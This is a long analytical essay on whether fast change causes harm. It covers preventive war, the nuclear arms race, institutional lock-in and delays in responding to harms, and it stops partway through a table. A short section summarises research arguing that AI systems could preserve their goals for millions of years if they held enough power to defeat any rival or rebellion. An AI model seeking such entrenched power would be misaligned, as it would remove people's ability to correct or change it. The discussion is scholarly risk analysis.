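Rapid growth can upset the balance of power between countries as well as politics within them. In the Musket Wars, tribes that had guns attacked neighbours who had none. A state may also attack because it is about to lose its advantage and wants to fight while it can still win.

### Why a declining state might fight

Wars destroy lives and property, so two governments in a dispute should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that they sometimes fail to do so. One reason he gives is that a rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can force it to keep that promise once it is strong.

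Suppose two states share the revenue of an oilfield for two periods. Each period's revenue is worth 1, a war costs each side 0.1, and the winner of a war now gets the revenue from both periods. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it.

If the declining state stays at peace, it can get at most all the revenue in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 0.3, that is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is then worth at most 1.2, so the declining state attacks now. If its chance falls only to 0.5, the second period is worth 0.4 to it. Peace can then be worth up to 1.4, and the two states can find a deal that both prefer to war.

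Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be invaded. Both sides know the odds exactly, so neither has misjudged the other.

This example compares a large fall in power with a small one. Adding a third period isolates the effect of speed, because the declining state's chance of winning can then fall from 0.7 to 0.3 either all at once or in two equal steps. War now is worth 2.0 to the declining state. The value of peace also depends on who sets the terms. Fearon lets the rising state make the demands, whereas Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting.

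| Who sets the terms | Chance falls to 0.3 at once | Chance falls to 0.5, then to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state | Peace worth up to 1.5, so war | Peace worth up to 1.9, so war |
| Declining state | Peace worth up to 1.7, so war | Peace worth up to 2.1, so no war |

The slower shift makes peace more attractive in both rows, and in Powell's version it prevents the war. Powell found that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. Speed itself causes the war in this case, because the same total shift can pass peacefully if it takes longer. But Krainin (2015) showed that a relatively slow shift can also cause a war if it persists, sometimes after a delay.

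Some weapons create a sudden shift in power even when nobody's arsenal is growing, because they favor whoever strikes first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose a state's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if it strikes second, and the two sides' combined losses from war are 0.2. Any agreement to leave each other alone will fail, because the 0.3 advantage of striking first is larger than those losses. Powell treats this as the same problem as other sudden shifts in power, since a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

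A rising state could avoid war by giving up some of its future strength. In the model in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), no shift in power leads to war, however large or fast, if states can bargain over their weapons and troops as well as over territory. If shifts in power do cause wars, something must have made such a bargain impossible or not worth making. Other countries or domestic politics may get in the way, and some sources of strength, such as a state's engineers or its birth rate, are harder to trade away than a planned battleship.

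### Germany and Russia in 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The First World War, which killed some nine million soldiers, is the most important example. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing to Japan in 1905, and French loans were paying for railways towards the German border. A programme adopted in 1914 would add nearly half a million men to the Russian army by 1917. Germany planned to defeat France before the Russians could mobilise, and faster Russian trains would ruin that plan. According to the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, the chief of the general staff told him in spring 1914 that Germany should fight soon, because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years.

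Fearon points out that a stronger Russia could have hurt Germany without attacking anyone, by pushing harder in the Balkans and destabilising Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but everyone would have known that it could break the promise once it had rearmed.

Fearon doubts that this fear produced the war on its own. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The fear made them more willing to risk a Russian refusal, and they underestimated that risk because they thought Russian warnings were a bluff. On 18 July Jagow predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Levy, drawing on the historian Fritz Fischer, gives a darker account in which German leaders wanted the war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would be blamed.

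If power was shifting towards Russia, Russia should have wanted to wait. Yet Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, describes how all of Europe's continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, and takes this as a sign of the limits of bargaining theory. They can't all have been right, and Van Evera (1984) blamed a mistaken faith in attack. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, but Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly, which gave every power a reason to attack first.

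That mistake is hard to blame on rapid change, because generals had had thirty years to get used to the machine gun. Observers had also watched it kill thousands of attackers in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905, but the generals drew the wrong lesson from that war.

Slower Russian rearmament would probably have helped somewhat. Without a deadline in 1917, German generals would have had a weaker case for fighting in the summer of 1914. But they also feared Russia's growing population and industry, which would have kept adding to its power for decades. A slower programme might only have postponed the crisis, but that would have allowed time for diplomats to settle other quarrels and for political leaders to be replaced.

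### Wars to stop a rival arming

Economic growth rarely changes the balance of power overnight. West Germany and Japan took decades to catch up with American incomes, and nobody in Washington proposed attacking them to prevent it. But a country that builds a nuclear weapon can transform its position with one test. Debs and Monteiro (2014) therefore argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government chooses to make.

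That choice changes the prediction. In this model, secrecy makes rapid shifts dangerous. If rivals can see the investment, a government that expects them to attack in response will not invest, and peace holds. If the government can hide the work, it may hope to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. They know this, so they may attack even without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

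Debs and Monteiro apply the idea to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. David Lake disagreed in a reply on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. He argued that officials in Washington were wrongly convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons, rather than uncertain about it. Saddam Hussein could have tried to prove them wrong, but preferred to leave Iran and his own Shia majority unsure. The Bush administration also considered what it would take to remove Saddam but ignored what it would take to govern Iraq afterwards. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, concluded that both governments had deceived themselves, and called for a theory of war that takes such behaviour into account.

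Others think weapons were not the main reason for the war. In a book reviewed by H-Diplo/ISSF, Ahsan Butt argues that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to restore its status after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If Butt is right, a smaller or slower Iraqi weapons programme would have made little difference to the decision to invade.

The wider record gives the theory some support. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimated the strength that leaders could expect each state to reach, and found that states were more likely to start a war against a state whose chances of winning were expected to rise. This doesn't prove that the expected rise caused the attacks, because a state that expects war has good reason to arm. Important exceptions include Germany and Japan. As Monteiro and Debs point out in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018), both were weak but rising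 when they went to war in the Second World War, whereas the models of Fearon and Powell imply that rising states should keep the peace and let their power grow.

### The fastest gain in destructive power

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. In July 1945 the United States tested an atomic bomb, and within a month it had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more. Estimates of the deaths in the two cities by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. In November 1952, fourteen years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, the United States set off a hydrogen device some 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, enough to destroy any city on Earth.

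For four of those years, only the United States had the bomb, and its leaders knew this would not last. Some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech calling for a war to compel cooperation for peace, but the Truman administration disowned it. American planners considered and rejected preventive war in 1950, and again under President Eisenhower in 1954.

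The bargaining model can explain this restraint if victory was less certain than the monopoly suggests. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun western Europe in response. In the two-period example, a state with an even chance of winning has no reason to attack, because war is worth 0.9 to it, while the first period's revenue alone may be worth 1. Timing also mattered, because American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in 1953, so the monopoly ended four years before most officials expected. But many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong, which the model does not account for.

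The United States and the Soviet Union came closer to war in October 1962, when the Americans discovered that the Soviets were installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Chadefaux cites the crisis as an example of bargaining over power, because Soviet bargaining strength would have jumped once the missiles were ready to fire. The Soviet Union removed the missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. This was an easier bargain than a Russian promise of restraint in 1914 because both sides could check that the missiles were gone.

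### Near misses

Some of the dangers came from trying things for the first time. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. But in 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and it released about 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. More time for small experiments might have revealed the error before the test.

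Other accidents came from keeping weapons ready to use:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later wrote that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding.
- During the Cuban crisis, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
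- In November 1979 someone at an American command centre loaded a training program into a live computer, which then showed a massive Soviet attack.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

The last two happened more than thirty years after Hiroshima. They are state risks because they came from having nuclear weapons rather than from inventing them. Petrov's case is partly an exception because the Soviet satellite system was still new. Even so, a country that took twice as long to build its arsenal could have had the same accidents once the weapons were on alert.

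Safeguards arrived much more slowly than the weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected its terms. American engineers began fitting coded locks to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies in 1963 and agreed that year to stop testing in the atmosphere. A treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968, and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. The world's stockpile still grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. It has since fallen to around 12,000, but New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

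### Would a slower bomb have been safer?

A one-year delay in developing the atomic bomb would have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the war would almost certainly have ended by then. Historians have long disputed how many people would have died in an invasion or blockade of Japan instead.

The benefits of a longer delay are harder to judge, because they depend on whether governments would have used the time to prepare weapon locks, emergency lines and treaties. Governments mostly adopted these safeguards after a scare. The emergency line between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis, and public anger about fallout from nuclear tests, such as the one in 1954, helped bring about the test ban. If people need to see a danger before they guard against it, delaying the bomb would also have delayed the safeguards.

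A delay might also have made the first use of the bomb worse. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, it had just a few fairly small ones, and pictures of the two ruined cities helped turn people around the world against using them again. If the first nuclear attack had come in 1960, several countries might have had hydrogen bombs ready to fire back. Both this scenario and the belief that a delay would have been harmless are speculation.

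Slower progress everywhere also would not have removed the temptation to strike first. If the United States and the Soviet Union had both taken twice as long after 1938 to build an atomic bomb, the American monopoly would have lasted about eight years instead of four. That would have given supporters of preventive war more time to persuade a president, and the United States more time to build enough bombs to win.

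The hydrogen bomb is a better case to examine, because people at the time proposed a delay. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a rush to build it, but three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1952 a panel also chaired by Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first test while the government tried to agree with the Soviet Union on a test ban. Neither side could easily have hidden such a large explosion, so each could have checked that the other was complying. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the investment would have been visible at the crucial step, which was the test.

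The United States held the test that November, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. He knew their thinking better than most, but no one offered a pause, so we can't know whether he was right. An agreed pause looks more promising than slowing science in general because it would have delayed the most destructive weapon without delaying diplomacy, but it required trust that the two governments lacked.

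### Flint's argument from human power

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (Flint, 2021) draws a broader lesson from cases like the bomb, and tries to justify worrying about AI with as few assumptions as possible. Flint argues that every powerful system so far, such as a court or a government, has depended on people to run it, and we can't redesign people by trial and error. AI may allow powerful systems that don't need people, so engineers could improve every part of them. Flint expects such systems to gain a great deal of power within years or decades, before humans lose control of them, if they ever do.

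Flint also argues from history that as humans have become far more powerful over the past few thousand years, the risk that they will destroy themselves has risen. By default, we should expect another quick gain in power to raise it again. Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth and the ability to remake the world. This would probably go badly, but it might go well if the teenager got the power slowly, as they became wiser. Flint accepts that some rapid gains in the past reduced existential risk, and that skilful development of AI need not increase it.

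One reader objected that the argument is circular. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, and before about 1945 nobody had reason to think that technology could cause one. You could say that Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century work on electricity raised existential risk because it eventually led to AI, but only if you already believed that AI was dangerous. The historical record alone would therefore not persuade anyone who doubted that danger.

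Flint had tried to avoid this by leaving AI out of the count. Even without AI, humans now face nuclear weapons and the possibility of engineered pandemics, neither of which existed a few thousand years ago. Flint also replied that a past without existential catastrophes proves little, because nobody would be here to discuss one. Most people agree that biological weapons could be dangerous enough to end humanity, even though they haven't done so. We have to judge the risk by how near people come to disaster and how badly they coordinate.

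Leaving AI out answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves very little history to draw on. For most of the ten thousand years Flint considers, people gained power without acquiring the means to destroy themselves. Almost all of the rise in risk comes from a few technologies of the past eighty years. Among them, nuclear weapons show that a rapid gain in power can be extremely dangerous, but one case can't establish what usually happens.

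Flint's history is also about how much power people have, not how quickly they got it. If developing nuclear weapons slowly had led to the same arsenals and rival governments, the risk would have risen just as much. The comparison to a teenager is a better argument for going slowly, because it assumes that wisdom grows with age. Governments did become more careful with nuclear weapons over time, but they learned much of this by having them.

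### What can survivors learn from surviving?

Flint's remark that nobody would be here to discuss an existential catastrophe points to survivorship bias in all such evidence, since we can study only the cases that humanity survived. The same bias affects the evidence on some smaller disasters. The foragers of Britain left no written account of the farmers' arrival, and conquered peoples have often left fewer records than their conquerors. But outsiders can usually still find out that a destroyed society existed, whereas nobody would be left to study the destruction of all humanity.

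A species' survival doesn't prove that its nuclear weapons are safe, because no one is left to record an extinction. Suppose a thousand inhabited planets have nuclear weapons, and the chance of extinction within eighty years is 50 per cent on half of them and 1 per cent on the other half. After eighty years, about 250 of the dangerous planets and 495 of the safer ones will still have historians, who can all truthfully write that their species has never been wiped out. If they all treat this record as proof of safety, the historians on about a third of the surviving planets will be wrong.

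Survival is still some evidence of safety here, since the share of safer planets has risen from a half to two-thirds. But philosophers disagree about whether the same reasoning works for us, because we can observe only one planet.

Events that would have left survivors are more useful evidence. On planets where nuclear weapons are more likely to cause extinction, historians should find more false alarms that nearly led to war, and more nuclear wars that killed millions of people but not everyone. Humans have had a worrying number of false alarms, but no nuclear attack in the more than eighty years since Nagasaki. Survivorship bias can't explain that, because even a war that destroyed ten cities would have left billions of people alive to record it.

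## Do fast transitions fix institutions and values for a long time?

Neolithic farmers could not go back to foraging because their population soon grew too large for foraging to support. Laws and values may become just as hard to change if later generations inherit them from people who were living through an upheaval.

Speed is to blame for this kind of lock-in only if such arrangements last, if people settle them during transitions rather than at other times, and if people settle them more firmly or with less thought when transitions are faster. Economists have studied at length whether arrangements last, but hardly anyone has tested whether speed makes a difference.

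### Ploughs and women's work

Researchers can look for lasting effects by comparing a society's distant past with its present. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested an idea the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with childcare, so in societies with ploughs men did more of the farming and women worked more at home. Boserup thought that people came to see this division as natural and continued to do so after they stopped farming.

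The team matched a database of how 1,265 ethnic groups lived before industrialisation to a map of the 7,612 languages people speak today. From this they estimated what share of each country's population had plough-using ancestors. They then compared that share with women's employment in 2000, allowing for income, climate and several features of the ancestors' societies.

Across 165 countries, an average of 51 per cent of women were in the labour force. The figure was about 12 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in countries where nobody's had.

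Alesina and colleagues used soil and climate to check whether societies that already kept women at home were quicker to take up the plough. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing much more than sorghum and millet do, so farmers on land that suits wheat had a reason to plough whatever they thought about women. Using these differences in land gave a similar result. They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who live under the same laws as their neighbours. Women whose families came from plough-using cultures were less likely to work, which suggests that parents had passed on the belief that women belong at home.

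Even if the whole effect is real, it leaves a lot of room for change. The study estimates that plough farming accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in women's employment between countries, as quoted on a Pomona College course page, *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024). In *Persistence*, a survey of this kind of research, Voth (2020) points out that attitudes to women's work have changed radically in about forty years. Voth also thinks the plough study would be more convincing if there were evidence that plough-using countries already had more unequal gender roles in, say, 1900.

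### Neighbours resemble each other

The main objection to such studies is statistical. Neighbouring countries tend to be alike in many ways, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, illustrated the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values of each. A standard test should find a link between unrelated variables about 5 per cent of the time, but here it found one 38 per cent of the time.

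Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, had already raised this objection to well-known results about the slave trade, medieval pogroms and colonial borders. Voth replied that Kelly had tested only the first and simplest comparison in each paper. One of the papers linked Protestantism to literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia. Random spatial noise did better than the real data 56 per cent of the time in that paper's simplest comparison, but 1 per cent of the time with its full set of controls.

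Conley and Kelly then tested 30 studies, using versions with full controls and correcting more thoroughly for geography. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the Prussian result was not one of them. For the plough, a link as strong as the one measured would arise by chance 18 or 28 per cent of the time, depending on the method. They write that history's legacies may be large or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

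Voth has since moved some way towards the critics. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) offer tools for handling an extreme form of this clustering, which they warn can produce spurious results. The evidence from immigrants' children has the same problem, because it still depends on differences between their families' countries of origin. Some things, including languages and religions, plainly last for centuries, but it is much less certain that a particular farming tool still affects who goes out to work.

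### The QWERTY keyboard

An arrangement can also last without anyone believing in it. The economic historian Paul David used the typewriter keyboard as an example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners settled on the QWERTY layout in the early 1870s, according to David partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Later machines no longer jammed in the same way, but by then typists had learned the layout and offices had bought machines to suit them. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, even though, in US Navy experiments David cited, its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

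This happens because of increasing returns, where each person who adopts something makes it more useful to the next. Suppose a keyboard layout is worth 10 points to a buyer, plus one point for every thousand typists who know it. A better layout would be worth 15 points before anyone had learned it. Buyers will choose the better one if it appears before 5,000 typists know the old one. After that they will choose the old one, and every new typist widens the gap. Inventors have five years to come up with the better layout if schools train 1,000 typists a year, but only two years if schools train 2,500.

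Here faster adoption makes a bad lock-in more likely, but only because inventors don't search for alternatives any faster. The danger depends on the relative speed of the two, much as it did in the earlier example, where safety measures developed on their own schedule.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less than typists who had practised more on QWERTY. QWERTY had also beaten several rival keyboards in the nineteenth century. If Dvorak's layout is only slightly better, keeping QWERTY was sensible, so its survival is good evidence that a standard can last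 150 years but not that lock-in does much harm.

Something may also last because the original reason for it still holds. A port can stay in the same place for centuries because the harbour is still good. Voth cites research on Japanese cities after 1945 finding that even the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not much alter where people lived and worked. In such cases a slower start would have led to the same result.

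### Critical junctures

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a period when people could have settled things differently. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), by Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, defines it as a relatively short time when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect an outcome. "Short" is relative to how long the results last. One of their measures divides the duration of the results by the length of the juncture, so a two-year crisis that produces a sixty-year settlement has a ratio of 30.

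A juncture can be critical even if nothing changes. If a parliament nearly adopts a reform but votes it down, the old system survives because people chose it. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore ask historians to establish which alternatives people considered at the time and what would probably have followed from each.

Anyone who starts from a long-lived institution and traces it back to its creation will miss the settlements that soon fell apart. Constitutions allow a fairer count because the failures are also on record. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) examines national constitutions since 1789 and estimates the life expectancy of a new one at 19 years. Most attempts to settle a country's institutions at a dramatic moment therefore don't outlive the people who made them.

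We can't use Capoccia and Kelemen's ratio to test whether haste causes lock-in. If two settlements last equally long, one that politicians reached in two years will score five times as high as one they reached in ten.

### The abolition of slavery

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument about values in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares history to molten glass, which can be shaped while it is hot but hardens as it cools. In ancient China, for example, several schools of thought competed for centuries. The Qin dynasty, which unified the country in 221 BCE, imposed a harsh doctrine called Legalism and fell after 15 years. Han emperors then favoured Confucianism, which remained the official doctrine, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century.

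MacAskill's main example is slavery, which most large societies had accepted for thousands of years. The campaign against it began largely among Quakers in the eighteenth century, and MacAskill argues that it could easily have failed or never started. If he is right, the world might have industrialised and still regarded slavery as normal.

Historians disagree about how likely abolition was. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies were declining and its industrialists no longer needed them. On that view, abolition would have come without the campaigners. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still flourishing when Parliament banned it in 1807. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), traced the British campaign to the crisis of the American Revolution and thought the campaign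 might well not have happened. Others give more credit to enslaved people, who won their freedom by force in Haiti and rebelled in their tens of thousands in Jamaica less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833.

The evidence on profits favours Drescher. Parliament also paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, which would be odd if slavery had already become worthless. But a trade that was profitable in 1807 might still have ended by 1900 for other reasons. The fact that nearly every country eventually abolished slavery doesn't show that abolition was inevitable, because these were not independent decisions. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other countries to follow.

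The industrial revolution also pushed people's values in more than one direction. While British campaigners against slavery were winning, British mills were buying more and more cotton from American plantations. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. If the mills had grown more slowly, American slavery might have been less profitable and easier to end.

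### An Englishman in 1780

People living through a transition may be unable to tell which of their choices will last. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk on AI risk, Garfinkel (2018) distinguished a period's importance from people's leverage over it. People have leverage only if events could go either way and the result will stay foreseeably good or bad far into the future. Garfinkel doubted that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done much to improve today's world.

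Garfinkel also thought that long-lasting lock-in was rare. The US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War are possible cases, but Garfinkel found few that had lasted for hundreds of years, apart from choices about the major religions. It is also hard to know which institutions or values to fix in place when so much else is about to change.

Abolition is the best counterexample to these doubts. In 1787, seven years after Garfinkel's imagined date, twelve men in London, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee to end the slave trade. If MacAskill and Brown are right that abolition was not inevitable, those men had a lasting effect that they intended. But they were not trying to steer industrialisation. Garfinkel may be right that nobody could have planned its course and still underestimate what people could do about a specific wrong they could already see.

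### Could AI preserve values for longer?

Every past attempt to lock in institutions or values has depended on people, who die and are replaced by successors with their own ideas. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the intellectual work humans do, could remove this limit.

If each new ruler has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the previous ruler's aims, the chance that the original aims survive ten successions is 35 per cent. Now suppose that an AI system keeps eleven copies of its goals, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year, and resets them all to the majority version once a year. The goals would change only if at least six copies were corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in two billion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which would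 not be true if they shared a flaw or if one person had access to them all.

Even if an institution's goals are stored accurately, someone still has to apply them to new situations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI systems could do this too, and that people could keep earlier versions of the systems to check whether later ones had drifted. They think an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if it also had enough power to defeat any rival or rebellion. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and it depends on people learning to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it.

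If they are right, the rarity of lock-in in the past is weak evidence that it will stay rare, because the forces that used to wear institutions down would no longer operate. Their argument doesn't address Garfinkel's other doubt about whether anyone could tell in advance which values would be good to preserve. In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel did not expect truly irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was quite rapid.

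### Does faster change settle things more firmly?

The persistence studies can't show whether fast transitions fix institutions and values for a long time, because they usually compare societies by what they adopted, not by how fast they adopted it. Alesina and colleagues suspected that the plough might have had a larger effect where people took it up early. They couldn't test this because their database gives adoption dates only for groups that got the plough after contact with Europeans.

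The closest statistical evidence suggests that rapid change weakens old values. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) measured how much the climate varied from one 20-year generation to the next between 500 and 1900. In a stable climate, methods that worked for your grandparents will probably work for you, so it makes sense to copy them. Giuliano and Nunn found that people care less about tradition today if the climate varied more between their ancestors' generations.

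That finding is shaky. It fell just short of significance when Conley and Kelly reanalysed it. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found that the study's code did not match its description in several places, and that correcting this made the relationship "more nuanced". The finding also concerns how tightly people hold on to old values in a changing world, and a society could drop its old values quickly and then cling to the new ones.

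A sudden collapse can free people from an old arrangement. Voth describes research on towns in Britain and France after the Roman Empire fell. British towns largely disappeared, and people in the Middle Ages often built new ones where there was better access to rivers or the sea. French towns survived, so people stayed on Roman sites that no longer suited their trade. The collapse spared later generations in Britain from being stuck with poorly located towns, though it must have been terrible for the townspeople at the time.

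Some fast reforms have lasted and others haven't. France's revolutionary government abolished slavery in its colonies in a single sitting in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 and it did not end for good until 1848. British campaigners spent 46 years winning emancipation, and nobody has reversed it. The long campaign may have built broader support, but Britain also didn't go through a seizure of power like Napoleon's. In Japan, American officials drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946. Japanese politicians revised the draft before it took effect, and then nobody amended it for at least 75 years. The Meiji constitution of 1889, which had taken years to prepare, also went without amendment until the new one replaced it. These cases show that a quickly drafted settlement can last, but they are too few and too different to show that fast drafting helps.

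They also provide little evidence on whether people make worse choices in a hurry. A hasty choice does lasting harm only if it is both bad and hard to undo, and researchers would have to measure the two separately. Archaeologists might be able to work out when different regions adopted the plough and how quickly it spread in each. Constitutional scholars could compare how long constitutions lasted with how long their drafters worked and how many alternatives they considered, including constitutions that failed. Railways may be the most promising case, because countries built their networks at very different speeds. Company records often show which track widths engineers considered, and later accounts show how much it cost to change the width.

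## Do societies respond to harm faster as change speeds up?

Laws and habits that suit an old technology can outlast it. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the delay in changing them "cultural lag". He argued that machines and materials usually change first, and that the laws, customs and organisations people need to live with them follow, sometimes decades later.

Ogburn's main example was accidents at work. By one estimate, these accidents killed about 25,000 American industrial workers in 1913 and disabled 700,000 for at least four weeks. An injured worker usually had to sue the employer, and a survey in Illinois found that only 53 per cent of those who got compensation received it within two years. Germany had introduced accident insurance in 1884, so a remedy already existed, but most American states didn't adopt one until the 1910s. Ogburn thought this was partly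 because representatives of the whole population had to pass a law that only some people needed.

Critics attacked Ogburn's idea of cultural lag as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*. They had a point, since someone has to decide when a law became overdue, and Ogburn admitted that both ends of a lag could be hard to date. The adaptation lag is a narrower idea, the time between when a harm appears and when there is an effective response to it.

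### The arithmetic of unsolved problems

If *r* new problems arise each year and each takes *L* years to solve on average, the number of unsolved problems at any time settles at

N = r × L

If a society faces one new problem a year and takes 20 years to respond to each, it has 20 open problems at any time. If it faces ten a year, it has 200, unless it cuts its response time to two years, which would keep the number at 20. Ogburn expected such lags to pile up as material change accelerated, and thought the backlog might end in revolution.

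A bigger backlog of unsolved problems doesn't necessarily mean more total harm. Suppose a transition creates 100 problems, each of which does the same damage every year until someone solves it 20 years later. The total is 2,000 problem-years of damage whether the problems arrive over a century or a decade. But the faster arrival raises the peak number of unsolved problems from about 20 to 100.

Speed therefore raises the total only if open problems make each other worse, if officials can't handle so many at once, or if each problem also grows faster. Over a 20-year lag, the use of a harmful product quadruples if it doubles every ten years, but grows a thousandfold if it doubles every two, unless everyone who wants the product has it sooner. A fixed lag does the most damage when products spread quickly, much as in the earlier model where safety improved on a fixed calendar.

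### Crawford's case that lags have shortened

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, argues that people who worry about the pace of change wrongly assume that our ability to adapt is fixed. He compares two industrial poisons that destroyed workers' jaws. Manufacturers began putting white phosphorus in matches in 1830, and most governments didn't ban it until about 1912, more than 80 years later. Radium paint, which made watch dials glow, came into use around 1914 and was gone by 1960 or perhaps 1970, at most 56 years later.

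Those intervals start with the product, but the comparison still holds if they start with the first evidence of harm. A Viennese doctor described the phosphorus disease in 1845, so the response took over 60 years. Dentists and doctors identified the radium disease in the mid-1920s. Workers had been swallowing the paint when they shaped their brushes with their lips, and within a few years employers had mostly stopped the practice.

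Crawford gives two reasons for the improvement. Scientists now monitor far more of the world and can spot dangers early, and journalists, transport and flexible factories allow a quicker response. But he warns that the examples came off the top of his head, that they may reflect confirmation bias, and that the trend may not continue. The examples also concern physical harms, while Alvin Toffler, the writer whose fear of "future shock" Crawford was answering, worried mostly about people becoming disoriented, which is much harder to date.

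In the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2013, the European Environment Agency judged that people were adopting technology faster while governments were acting more slowly on complex, connected problems. The agency didn't measure either trend across all hazards.

### Seven response times

The first volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), has 14 case studies. Each author had to say when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did. The periods in the table below also start with that warning, and they end in the year when a government or manufacturer made the decision that later reduced the harm substantially. The last column gives the range that other reasonable dates would produce.

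| Harm | First credible warning | Effective decision | Lag | Lag with other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in British mills | 1784 | 1833 | 49 years | 18 to 134 years |
| Sewage in London | 1849 | 1858 | 9 years | 4 to 33 years |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1984 | 86 years | 1 to 100 years |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1922 | 1973 | 51 years | 8 to 73 years |
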